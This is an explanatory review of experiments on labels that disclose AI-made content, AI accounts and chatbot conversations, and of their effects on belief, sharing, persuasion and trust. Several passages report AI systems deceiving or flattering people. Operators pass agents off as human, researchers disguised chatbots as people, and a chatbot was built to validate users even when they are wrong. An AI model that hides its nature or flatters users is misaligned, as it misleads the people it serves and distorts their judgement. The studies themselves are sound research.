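# Do disclosure labels for AI agents on platforms change user trust and behavior?

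## What disclosure labels are and how their effects are measured

A disclosure label is a notice telling people online that AI made what they are looking at or that they are dealing with an AI. Early proposals for such labels mostly concerned AI-made images and video. By 2026 platforms were also labeling automated accounts, and the EU AI Act had begun to require that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own over several steps, for example by posting, replying or buying on someone's behalf. It may need one label on its profile, another on a picture it posts, and a third for anyone who writes to it.

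### Accounts, posts and conversations

An account label is a notice on a profile that the account is automated or run by AI. Reddit gives automated accounts that follow its rules an "App" tag. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that anyone who sees the tag is "interacting with a machine, not a person", according to Social Media Today. Reddit put the tag on these accounts' posts until 31 March 2026 and has put it on their profiles since then, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

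A content label is a notice that AI made or altered a particular post, image or text. Meta's "AI info" tag is one example.

An interaction disclosure is a statement telling a person that they are talking to an AI. It may be a banner above the chat window, which is how many companies meet the new European rule, or an honest answer when someone asks. *RealityTest* (2026) collected reports, from a survey and from Reddit, of times when people had been unsure whether they were talking to a human. The reports fell into three groups. In some, a company had automated its customer service without saying so. In others, someone used AI to mislead people for gain. The rest came from users of AI companions, who knew at first that they were talking to software but could become less sure of it as the relationship went on.

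The distinction between labeling accounts and labeling posts is blurry, because a platform decides where each label appears. Bluesky's developer guide, *Labels and moderation*, distinguishes a label on an account, which puts a warning on every post the account makes, from a label on a profile, which people see only when they open the profile or find it in a list. Someone scrolling a feed could therefore read many posts from an account with a profile label without seeing the label.

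### Who applies the label

The operator of an automated account often applies its disclosure label. X's *About automated account labels* describes a label that the person managing a bot switches on, which also links the bot to that person's own account. On Reddit, developers register their apps to get the label. TikTok and YouTube require uploaders to declare realistic AI-made material, as LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) explain in *Unspectacular Feed*. They class such self-declared labels as conventional signals because a false declaration is easy to make, so the label is only as reliable as its enforcement. Instagram tightened its enforcement in September 2026, when it announced that it would recommend AI influencer profiles less if they hid that they were AI, as Clarke (2026) reported in *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*.

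Platforms also apply labels themselves. This is easiest for material made with their own AI tools, which TikTok and YouTube label automatically. For files made elsewhere, a platform can look for technical traces such as signed records of origin or invisible watermarks, though a screenshot of a picture doesn't keep its signed records.

If no trace of a post's AI origin survives, an automatic detector can only estimate whether AI made it. X was testing labels based on such detection in November 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, describes tags that state why the system flagged a post, so that its creator can dispute the decision, and warns that false positives could annoy creators. Detectors can therefore label human work as AI-made, an error that honest self-declaration rarely produces. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit of Instagram, TikTok,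 X and YouTube, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) report that creators applied most of the labels found in earlier audits, but that platforms now apply a larger share.

### Process labels and harm labels

In *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2024), Chloe Wittenberg and three colleagues distinguish process labels, which describe how something was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. They argue that anyone planning a labelling scheme should first decide which of these aims it serves. An AI-drawn cartoon of a talking dog needs a process label at most, while an old, genuine photograph with a false caption needs a harm label even though no AI was involved.

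The two aims also imply different tests of success. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, note that a process label covers both harmless and misleading material, so its designers might want it to inform viewers without changing what they share or comment on. A harm label fails if it changes neither belief nor sharing.

Wording affects whether people read a label as describing how content was made or as warning that it is misleading. In a working paper by David Rand, Ziv Epstein and others, summarised by MIT Sloan, people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China associated "AI generated" with content made using AI. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. Most people therefore understand "AI generated" as intended, but they can still draw further conclusions from it. LeeYouk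 and Karahalios note that creators may withhold disclosure because they fear viewers will take a label about how content was made as a warning.

Account labels and interaction disclosures are nearly always process labels. For example, "automated" and "you are chatting with an AI" identify the source but don't describe its intentions.

### What people hope labels will do

One hope is that labels will let people leave a conversation if they don't want to argue with software. Another is that people will adjust their trust to suit the source. The hope that dominates public debate is that labels will help people resist deception, but the operators who gain from passing their agents off as human are the ones who have to apply the labels.

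A fall in trust is good only if the labelled account deserved less trust than it was getting. X's help page lists disaster early warning systems among its examples of useful bots. Suppose that followers believe 80 percent of the alerts from such a bot, and that 95 percent of its alerts are correct. A label that pushes belief down to 60 percent makes those followers less safe. The same fall would do them good if the account were a scammer whose posts were true one time in ten. A survey question about average trust would give the same result in both cases, so measuring whether labels lower trust is not enough to judge them.

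In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found in experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The label therefore improved people's judgments of false headlines but worsened their judgments of true ones. Still, *From AI labels to trust*, a study of AI-made videos, argues that some loss of confidence can be right, because viewers who learn that a video is synthetic may have good reason to rely on it less.

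### What the studies measure

A label can affect people only if they notice it, so researchers usually ask participants afterwards whether they remember one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which 97.8 percent of those shown a prominent AI label remembered seeing one, as did 29.5 percent of those shown no label. Recall is therefore an imprecise measure, and some laboratories record attention directly. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) tracked participants' eye movements and the electrical activity of their brains. It found that a label changed brain responses linked to categorizing and re-evaluating what a person sees, but not a response linked to emotion.

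People who notice a label may not believe it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed Americans AI-written policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label. Of the people who saw a label, 92 percent believed it. Among those who saw no label, 39 percent thought the author was human, 31 percent thought it was an AI, and the rest were unsure, so a label could change what many of them believed. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, a label could change very little, because at least 98 percent of participants knew they were talking to an AI with or without the notice.

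Perceived accuracy is how true people judge a claim to be. Discernment is the gap between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. If readers believe 70 percent of true headlines and 40 percent of false ones, the gap is 30 points. A label that lowers both figures by 10 points leaves the gap at 30, so readers have become more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

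Trust in an account is broader than belief in one of its posts. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in their review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, describe trust as a willingness to rely on someone under uncertainty, and credibility as the believability of a message or its source. They warn that trust can fall while credibility holds steady. For example, a shopper might believe everything an AI sales agent writes about a kettle and still refuse to give it a card number.

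Engagement covers liking, sharing, replying and clicking. Survey experiments record what people say they would do, which is simple to collect but which people can easily overstate, while data from live platforms record what people did. Wittenberg and colleagues measured engagement separately from belief because people share things for many reasons besides accuracy, such as entertainment.

Persuasion is the change in a person's opinion after a message or conversation, usually measured by asking for a rating from 0 to 100 before and after. It needs to be measured separately from opinion of the source because people can think less of a source and still follow it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot built to flatter them. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered their opinion of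 the chatbot but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

Choices made with real money at stake are the measure that people can least easily fake, and the one researchers use least. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports a ten-round game, played for real money, in which each player saw a "Human" or "AI" label beside each opponent. Every player was human, and the researchers told them so at the end. This design cleanly isolates the effect of the label, but it doesn't measure how people respond to anything an AI does.

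### How to read the results

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the label. Gallegos and colleagues assigned 1,601 people to see a label naming an expert AI model, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label. With groups that size, differences in age, politics or temperament roughly even out, so a remaining difference in the results comes from the label. Gallegos and colleagues argue that the unlabelled group is the right baseline for judging a labelling law, because most proposals would leave human work unlabelled.

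A natural experiment replaces random assignment with a change outside the researchers' control, such as a new platform rule, and compares affected and unaffected accounts. For example, researchers could study Reddit's move of the "App" tag to profiles by counting replies to tagged accounts before and after 31 March 2026 and comparing the difference with the change in replies to human accounts over the same weeks. Such a study would measure behaviour on a real platform, but it assumes that replies to both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which nobody can check directly.

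An effect size is the amount by which the label changed the result. In an invented experiment, 1,000 people see the same account, half with an AI label and half without. In the unlabelled group, 40 percent would reply to the account, compared with 34 percent in the labelled group. The effect is a fall of 6 percentage points. A journalist might also correctly call it a 15 percent fall, since 6 is 15 percent of 40.

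Now suppose the same people also rate their trust in the account from 0 to 100, and the averages are 60 without the label and 55 with it. Whether 5 points is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary. Cohen's *d* takes this into account by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of answers around the average. If the standard deviation is 20, then

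*d* = (55 − 60) / 20 = −0.25.

With an effect of this size, the average person in the labelled group trusts the account less than about 60 percent of the unlabelled group do. By convention, a standardized difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Wittenberg and colleagues report their effects in standard deviations, which can be interpreted the same way.

Calling an effect "small" by convention can mislead. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot without any notice moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A notice that also revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions reduced that shift by 6.8 points, or about half, although the standardized effect was small (*d* = 0.25).

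"No significant effect" means that the data cannot distinguish the effect from zero. How much that rules out depends on the confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Gallegos and colleagues estimated the difference in persuasion between the AI label and no label at 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. This rules out a 5-point effect but not a 1-point effect, which could matter across millions of readers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set a range of 3.7 points either side of zero in advance, then tested whether the effect of the plain AI label fell within it and found that it did.

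### What researchers study and what the rules cover

Most of this research concerns content labels, much of it on news headlines and images. Even there, the evidence is more limited than the number of papers suggests. Of the 47 studies Licenji and Hoxha found on how audiences respond to AI in journalism, only 10 examined disclosure itself. The others varied who appeared to have written the story. Studies also tend to test one wording at a time. For example, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a single format, chosen to match labelling rules in several jurisdictions.

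Far fewer studies test account labels, although platforms now ask automated accounts to carry them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that regulators writing rules for chatbots applied the logic of content labels to conversations, where it probably does not fit. They add that their results do not show whether labels help in feeds, where users may not know who or what produced a post.

Research on autonomous agents is even scarcer. The chatbots in these experiments talk, but they do not post, buy or approach strangers, and the "AI" opponents in the bargaining game were people. A label on an agent's account covers everything the agent does afterward, including actions its operator did not foresee, whereas a label on an image covers something already finished. Results for one cannot be assumed to apply to the other, so each finding needs to be reported with what was labeled (a post, an account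 or a conversation) and whether an AI was actually involved or only claimed by the label.

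## Survey experiments on labelled posts: belief, credibility and engagement

Most experiments on AI labels recruit volunteers from paid online panels, who may know more about AI than the public does. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, by Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt of the London School of Economics, instead used 3,861 participants from a panel that a polling company builds from randomly chosen British addresses. Its results therefore describe the British public better than results from volunteers would.

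In mid-2024, all participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". Those readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six lowering their rating by one point. The label also lowered interest in learning more about the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale.

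Support for basic income fell by only 0.02 points and worry about online misinformation by 0.01, and neither drop was statistically significant. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt suggest that support for a policy rests on settled political views, which one article can't easily change. Their result agrees with that of Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labels did not make policy messages less persuasive.

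Half the sample first read a short explanation of generative AI, which mentioned that news outlets had begun using it. The explanation shrank the loss of perceived accuracy caused by the label by 0.16 points, though the researchers had expected it to make the loss larger. Combined with the average loss across the sample, this implies a drop of roughly 0.24 points among people who read no explanation and 0.08 among people who did. The researchers guess that the explanation made AI writing seem ordinary. Of the people who read it, 53 percent said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure, so part of the drop in 2024 may have come from unfamiliarity.

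### Adding a warning about harm

The ChatGPT sentence was a process label. Wittenberg and colleagues tested whether a label worded around harm has a larger effect. They showed each participant one post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. Participants then did an unrelated task to take their minds off the label before rating how much they believed the post's claim.

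In the first experiment, in October 2023, 3,223 Americans saw a post with either no label or one of four labels. The "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. The "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27, which was significantly more. The "False" label, which came with a mention of independent fact-checkers, lowered it by 0.23, which was not significantly different from the effect of "AI-Generated".

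Those labels differed in several ways at once, so the researchers built labels from separate parts for the second experiment, which they ran with 4,356 people in December 2023. A statement that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations on average, and a statement that the image "could mislead people" lowered it by 0.14. A label with both statements lowered belief by 0.34, which means that about 63 percent of people who saw no label believed the post more than the average person who saw both statements. Neither statement strengthened the other's effect, and if anything the effects overlapped.

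Stated willingness to share changed less. Across all the labels combined, it was 0.15 standard deviations lower for labelled posts in the first experiment and 0.11 lower in the second. The labels had no clear effect on commenting, and those that mentioned only AI had little effect on any form of engagement. LeeYouk and Karahalios conclude that a label mentioning harm, or both harm and AI, is better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

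A platform can therefore use a plain "AI-generated" label to tell people where a picture came from without discouraging engagement, though it should expect people to believe the post somewhat less. To slow the spread of a falsehood, it needs a label that mentions harm, and it must first establish that the post is misleading, which a watermark detector can't do.

### Longer labels and vaguer ones

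*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 105 university students saw six AI-made images with labels of three lengths. The shortest read "AI-generated", the middle one also described the image and named the AI model, and the longest added that the image might not accurately represent real events. Students found the longest label clearest and most informative, and trusted it more than the shortest. Label length did not change how believable they found the images or how willing they were to like, share or comment.

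Chen and colleagues infer that platforms can add detail to labels without losing engagement. Every AI image in their experiment carried a label, so the results support only a comparison between long and short labels, not between either kind and no label. With 105 students and six images, the experiment could also easily miss a small effect.

Detailed disclosures can also have drawbacks. LeeYouk and Karahalios describe an experiment on news disclosures that explained how the outlet used AI, who oversaw it and who was accountable. Readers preferred the detailed version and checked sources more often, but they also reported less trust and were less inclined to subscribe. The extra source checking is good if the aim is careful reading, but a publisher may care only about the lower interest in subscribing.

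For *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four real health posts from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the main US public health agency, in December 2024. Some participants saw the notice "This message was generated by AI", while others saw "edited" instead of "generated". Disclosure lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and "edited" did no better than "generated". Altay and Gilardi, by contrast, had found that the penalty on headlines disappeared when they explained that AI had only helped with tasks such as improving clarity. Readers seem to need that explanation, which is hard to fit into a busy feed.

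Vague labels did worse than clear ones in two simulated video feeds. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used one feed modelled on the Chinese video site Bilibili, with 371 participants, and another modelled on the Chinese version of TikTok, with 389. Each person watched three short videos that carried no label, "Content generated by AI", or "Suspected AI, please verify". Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "I will refuse to accept some similar content on social media".

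In the Bilibili version, average avoidance was 3.37 without a label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the "suspected" label. In the TikTok version, the "suspected" label raised avoidance from 3.23 to 4.45, a large effect (*d* = 0.88). The clear label did not significantly change avoidance in either experiment. The TikTok version also included labels that contradicted how the video had been made, and avoidance was higher with these (3.96) than with labels that matched the video (3.31).

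Gong and colleagues attribute the avoidance to the mental discomfort of seeing a convincing video beside a notice that it may be fake, which viewers can resolve by scrolling on. Participants who reported more discomfort also reported more avoidance, but the researchers measured both in the same session, so the correlation can't establish that one caused the other. Unlike the clear label, the "suspected" label both expressed doubt and gave viewers a task, so they may have been avoiding the task.

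Platforms that label posts by automatic detection could state that the detection is uncertain without asking viewers to resolve the uncertainty, but none of these experiments tested that wording.

### Likes, shares and clicks

The largest drops in engagement come from posts meant to move people. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, describes two online experiments that Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer of Copenhagen Business School published in 2026. Almost 700 participants saw identical posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Some posts were factual, such as a product description. Others were emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset. Emotional engagement fell by these amounts compared with the human label:

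| Type of post | "AI-enhanced" | "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | about 24 percentage points | about 46 percentage points |
| Factual | about 13 percentage points | about 27 percentage points |

Wessel's explanation is that people come to social media for other people, and object less when AI polishes a person's post than when it replaces the person.

But the comparison posts were labelled as human-made, which may itself make a post more appealing, so these figures could overstate the negative effect of an AI label alone. When Long and colleagues tested this with health posts, a notice denying any use of AI raised credibility only slightly compared with no notice, and the difference could be due to chance. A label of human authorship may help a sunset post more than it helps advice about strep throat.

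In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) analysed engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced AI disclosures and found that the disclosures reduced it there too. They then ran six experiments.

Creators don't choose at random which posts to make with AI, so platform data like TikTok's can't on their own fully separate the effect of a label from the effect of the post itself. Experiments help separate the two. Carney and colleagues found that viewers of labelled posts felt less of a parasocial connection, the one-sided sense of knowing someone they only watch, and assumed the creator had made less effort. Signs that the creator had worked hard reduced the penalty.

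A label may hurt a post less in a real feed than in a survey. Survey participants look at the post because the survey asks them to, but many people scrolling TikTok may never notice the label.

*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports that LinkedIn authors' AI-written or AI-edited posts drew more comments and reactions than the same authors' other posts. The study compared posts by how they were written, whether or not readers recognised the use of AI. If AI writing raises engagement and a label lowers it, authors who use AI get the most engagement by leaving the label off.

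The timing of a disclosure can affect both how people react to a post and how much they trust its source. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer found that telling people only after they had seen an emotional post reduced the penalty for AI-enhanced posts by about 13 percentage points, but made no difference for fully AI-generated ones. In a study by Long and colleagues, some participants learned afterwards, from what the survey described as news reports, that the CDC had used AI and decided not to disclose it. They rated the agency's trustworthiness half a point lower on a seven-point scale than people who had seen the notice from the start. Both results can be right, because the first study measured feelings about a post and the second measured trust in an institution caught hiding something.

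Long and colleagues also measured two behaviors. Participants rarely clicked a link to more information, and did so equally rarely with and without the notice. Those who had seen the notice did worse on factual questions about the posts. The researchers report that they retained 17 percent less, but this overstates the loss, because the 17 percent is a reduction in the odds of a correct answer. Participants overall got about 79 percent of answers right, and cutting those odds by 17 percent lowers that to about 76 percent, a difference of about a quarter of a question on an eight-question quiz.

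### Whether labels help people tell true from false

Wittenberg and colleagues showed participants only misleading images, and Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed them only one policy article, so neither team could measure how well participants told true content from false. Altay and Gilardi tested their label on both true and false headlines, and it lowered belief in both.

In a Chinese experiment, labelling posts as AI-generated made readers worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. Between March and May 2024, 433 people each read eight science posts in the style of the social network Weibo, four accurate and four false, on topics such as food safety and heart health. GPT-4 had written all of them. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts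 by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, ran the most informative test of discernment. In April 2025 they showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each post paired a claim with a picture, and participants had to decide whether the claim was true. Half the claims were true and half the pictures were AI-made, with AI pictures as likely to accompany true claims as false ones. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI picture. For another group, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a third of the posts.

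The two groups that saw labels differed from the group without them as follows:

| Picture | Claim | Correct answers where labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | More |
| AI-made | True | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | No difference |

People correctly rejected 84.9 percent of false claims when the AI picture carried a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. But labels also led them to doubt more true claims with AI pictures and believe more false claims with ordinary photographs. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan set out to test directly this last effect, on posts without labels.

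To find out whether people had become better judges or merely more cautious, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used signal detection theory, which measures skill and caution separately. Let *H* be the share of true claims a person accepts and *F* the share of false claims they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with one half at zero. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

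*d′* measures how well a reader tells true claims from false ones, and *c* measures caution, with positive values for someone inclined to answer "false". A hypothetical reader who accepts 60 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones has a *d′* of 0.78 and a *c* of 0.14. If a label lowers those rates to 50 and 22 percent, *c* rises to 0.39 while *d′* barely changes, at 0.77, so the reader is more cautious but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

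In the experiment, average skill was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This difference is tiny and barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels damage judgement, but there was no sign of the improvement that advocates of labels hope for. Average caution did not change, because people became more suspicious of labelled posts and less suspicious of unlabelled ones.

In the group with mislabelled posts, people still relied on the label when they judged claims beside AI pictures. Yet participants did not trust the labelling much. Even among those whose labels were all correct, 67.3 percent thought they had noticed AI pictures without one. Three quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. Some people in the researchers' earlier focus groups had worried about mislabelling, and one group feared that wrong labels on historical photographs could make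 people doubt the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Whether relying on labels helps readers depends on how often labelled and unlabelled posts are true. Suppose a reader judges posts by the label alone, believing 60 percent of unlabelled posts and 40 percent of labelled ones. In a feed like the experiment's, where labelled and unlabelled posts are equally often true, this reader believes half of the true posts and half of the false ones. But in a feed with 100 labelled posts, of which 10 are true, and 100 unlabelled posts, of which 80 are true, the same reader believes about 58 percent of the true posts and 44 percent of the false ones.

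The researchers encountered a version of this second feed while preparing their materials. They couldn't find enough true claims illustrated with AI pictures on fact-checking sites, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to be true. But fact-checkers mostly examine suspicious posts, so their collections are weak evidence of what an ordinary feed contains. As more people illustrate true stories with AI, the label becomes a less reliable guide to whether a post is true.

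### Aversion, neutrality or falsehood

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a machine's work less than a person's even when the two are equally good, is the usual explanation for lower belief in labelled posts. As far as the researchers knew, people had made every post in the CDC experiment, so worse AI text can't explain its results. The experiment doesn't show what readers took the label to mean. Aversion best explains the results for emotional posts, since viewers liked a sunset picture less when it was labelled, even though its accuracy hardly matters.

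Some people may instead take "AI-generated" to mean that the claim is false. The results of Höltervennhoff and colleagues fit this explanation better than dislike of AI. Dislike can explain why people doubted true claims beside labelled pictures, but it doesn't readily explain why they became more willing to believe false claims beside ordinary photographs. People who mistook the label for a fact-check would do both, because they would take a missing label as a sign that the claim was true. The researchers raise another possibility, that labels drew attention to AI fakes and away from older kinds of deception, such as a real photograph with a false caption. They didn't ask participants what the label meant to them, so the study can't distinguish between these two explanations.

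The label could also make a claim seem more objective, because people sometimes assume that machines are impartial. The Chinese researchers used this idea to explain why false posts gained credibility, and pointed to favourable attitudes to AI in China. But if this were the only effect, accurate posts should have gained credibility too, and they lost it. The researchers therefore suggested that readers also judge the explanations in accurate posts more harshly, because they think of AI as competent but cold.

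A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of everything, so their ratings moved towards the middle of the scale. A pretest had kept only accurate posts that scored above 3.5 out of 5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so this shift would lower the ratings of accurate posts and raise those of false ones. There is some evidence against this explanation. Among people with more negative attitudes to AI, credibility ratings fell more for accurate posts and, on one of the two topics, rose less for false ones, so opinions about AI played some part. An experiment with posts that start near the middle of the scale would help to distinguish the two explanations, because uncertainty would leave their ratings unchanged and a belief that machines are neutral would raise them.

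Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt state that their experiment can't distinguish between such explanations. Their label also named ChatGPT, so readers may have been reacting to that product in particular.

### Survey conditions and real feeds

Participants in these surveys see labels under unusual conditions. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to spot false claims, and told those who would see labels that the platform labelled images that might be AI-made. Participants given those instructions will look for clues to truth, and the label is an obvious one. Most people scrolling a feed aren't trying to judge anything. The experiments that asked about liking and sharing also mostly recorded intentions rather than actual behavior.

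Each survey also took only a few minutes, in one sitting. A label is still fairly new to a participant who has seen it on one article or a dozen posts in a row, so these surveys can't be used to predict how the same person will react after a year of seeing it daily. Researchers also chose the posts, and some picked claims that fact-checkers had already examined, which are more contentious than most of what people see, and hid the like counts and familiar names that readers normally use to judge a post.

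Some of the data are also old for a subject that changes this fast. Wittenberg and colleagues surveyed Americans in late 2023 and published in 2025, and the Chinese data from spring 2024 appeared in 2026. At the time of the British survey, 58 percent of people in the UK had heard of ChatGPT and 7 percent used it weekly. A short explanation of AI cut the British penalty by about two thirds, so the penalty might be smaller today. It might also be larger, if wider experience of AI-made junk has led people to expect AI content to be bad. Höltervennhoff and colleagues similarly note that their experiment could come out differently in a few years if people distrust labelled images only because they dislike AI.

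## Experiments on persuasion and advice from labelled AI

People can doubt a source and still adopt its view. When an article was labelled as written by ChatGPT, British readers rated it as less accurate, but their support for basic income was almost the same as without the label. Earlier evidence on whether labels weaken persuasion was mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated the source of some advice as less competent when told it was an AI, but were no less likely to say they would use the advice. In another, people rated arguments labelled as AI-written as less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human, though the ratings don't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

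### Policy messages from an "expert AI model"

Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write one message on each of four little-discussed policies, then corrected its factual errors by hand. The messages argued that deliberately altering the climate is too risky, that importing medicines weakens safety controls, that college athletes should earn salaries, and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*). Each participant read one message.

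People's views moved towards the message by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The shift was 1.04 points smaller when the label credited an "expert AI model" than when it credited a human policy expert, but this difference could be due to chance. The shift was almost the same with the AI label as with no label, and the confidence interval rules out the AI label having reduced the message's effect by more than about 18 percent. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

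Disbelief can't explain this, since 94.6 percent of people who saw the AI label believed it. When the researchers excluded everyone who doubted their label, the AI label still had no effect compared with no label. The gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants moved 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human one. Attributing a message to a human expert may therefore make it slightly more persuasive, at least for some readers.

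The word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust of AI, so a plainer or more sceptical label could have a larger effect. The messages also relied on facts and expert opinion. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a label might reduce persuasion more when AI imitates a personal appeal, which is what an agent posing as an ordinary user would probably write.

### The same chatbot introduced as a person

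Two experiments gave the same chatbot different identities while it argued against people's unfounded beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told 955 people that they were talking either to an AI or to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in other beliefs that experts reject fell by about 5. Neither drop differed significantly between the two groups. However, the disguise only partly worked. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent later described the other party as human, while 21 percent suspected an AI.

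In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to the Covid-19 vaccine and told some that the chatbot was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Artificial delays and spelling mistakes made this more convincing. Confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among participants who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. Participants also saw the labelled AI as less neutral.

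Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when the topic is their own health, and that people had become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. The method may also have widened the gap, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and those people may have been harder to persuade. Still, if part of the gap is real, an operator gains influence by passing an agent off as human, and a label disclosing the AI removes that advantage.

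### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

Advice about one's own conduct is a harder test, because flattering answers are pleasant to believe. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the flattering chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's side of a real conflict as reasonable and justified. Each conversation lasted eight turns. One group saw no banner, and the rest saw one of three. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that such flattery had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

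Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right and whether they intended to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the differences from the group without a banner as Cohen's *d*.

| Outcome | Basic AI banner | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
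| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The stronger warnings lowered trust slightly, but no figure in the last two rows is statistically significant.

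The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the study's title suggests. With the strongest warning, perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09, though only the first effect is significant. The confidence interval for the second extends to −0.20, past the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that mattered, so a small benefit remains possible. There is firmer evidence that the strongest warning did not make people more willing to repair the relationship, because the effect was close to zero and the interval excludes a gain of more than 0.09.

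Every participant talked to the flattering version, so the experiment can't show how much influence the warnings could have removed. Earlier experiments of the same kind found that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

The researchers suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and none of the banners reduced that feeling. They also suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others without believing it sways them.

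### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

Viewers who believe a warning that a video is fake have no good reason to let the video influence them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a one-minute deepfake in which a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some participants first read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group watched a version in which background noise covered the incriminating words. All participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

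In the second experiment, with 275 participants, the average rating was 2.14 after the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 after the deepfake with the warning, and −0.29 in the control group. The warning removed about 63 percent of the video's effect. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, 52 of those who received the warning agreed that the video was fake. Their average rating was still 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and more than half of them relied on the video's content to conclude that the official was guilty. A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a vegan influencer's fake confession to eating a burger and had a similar result.

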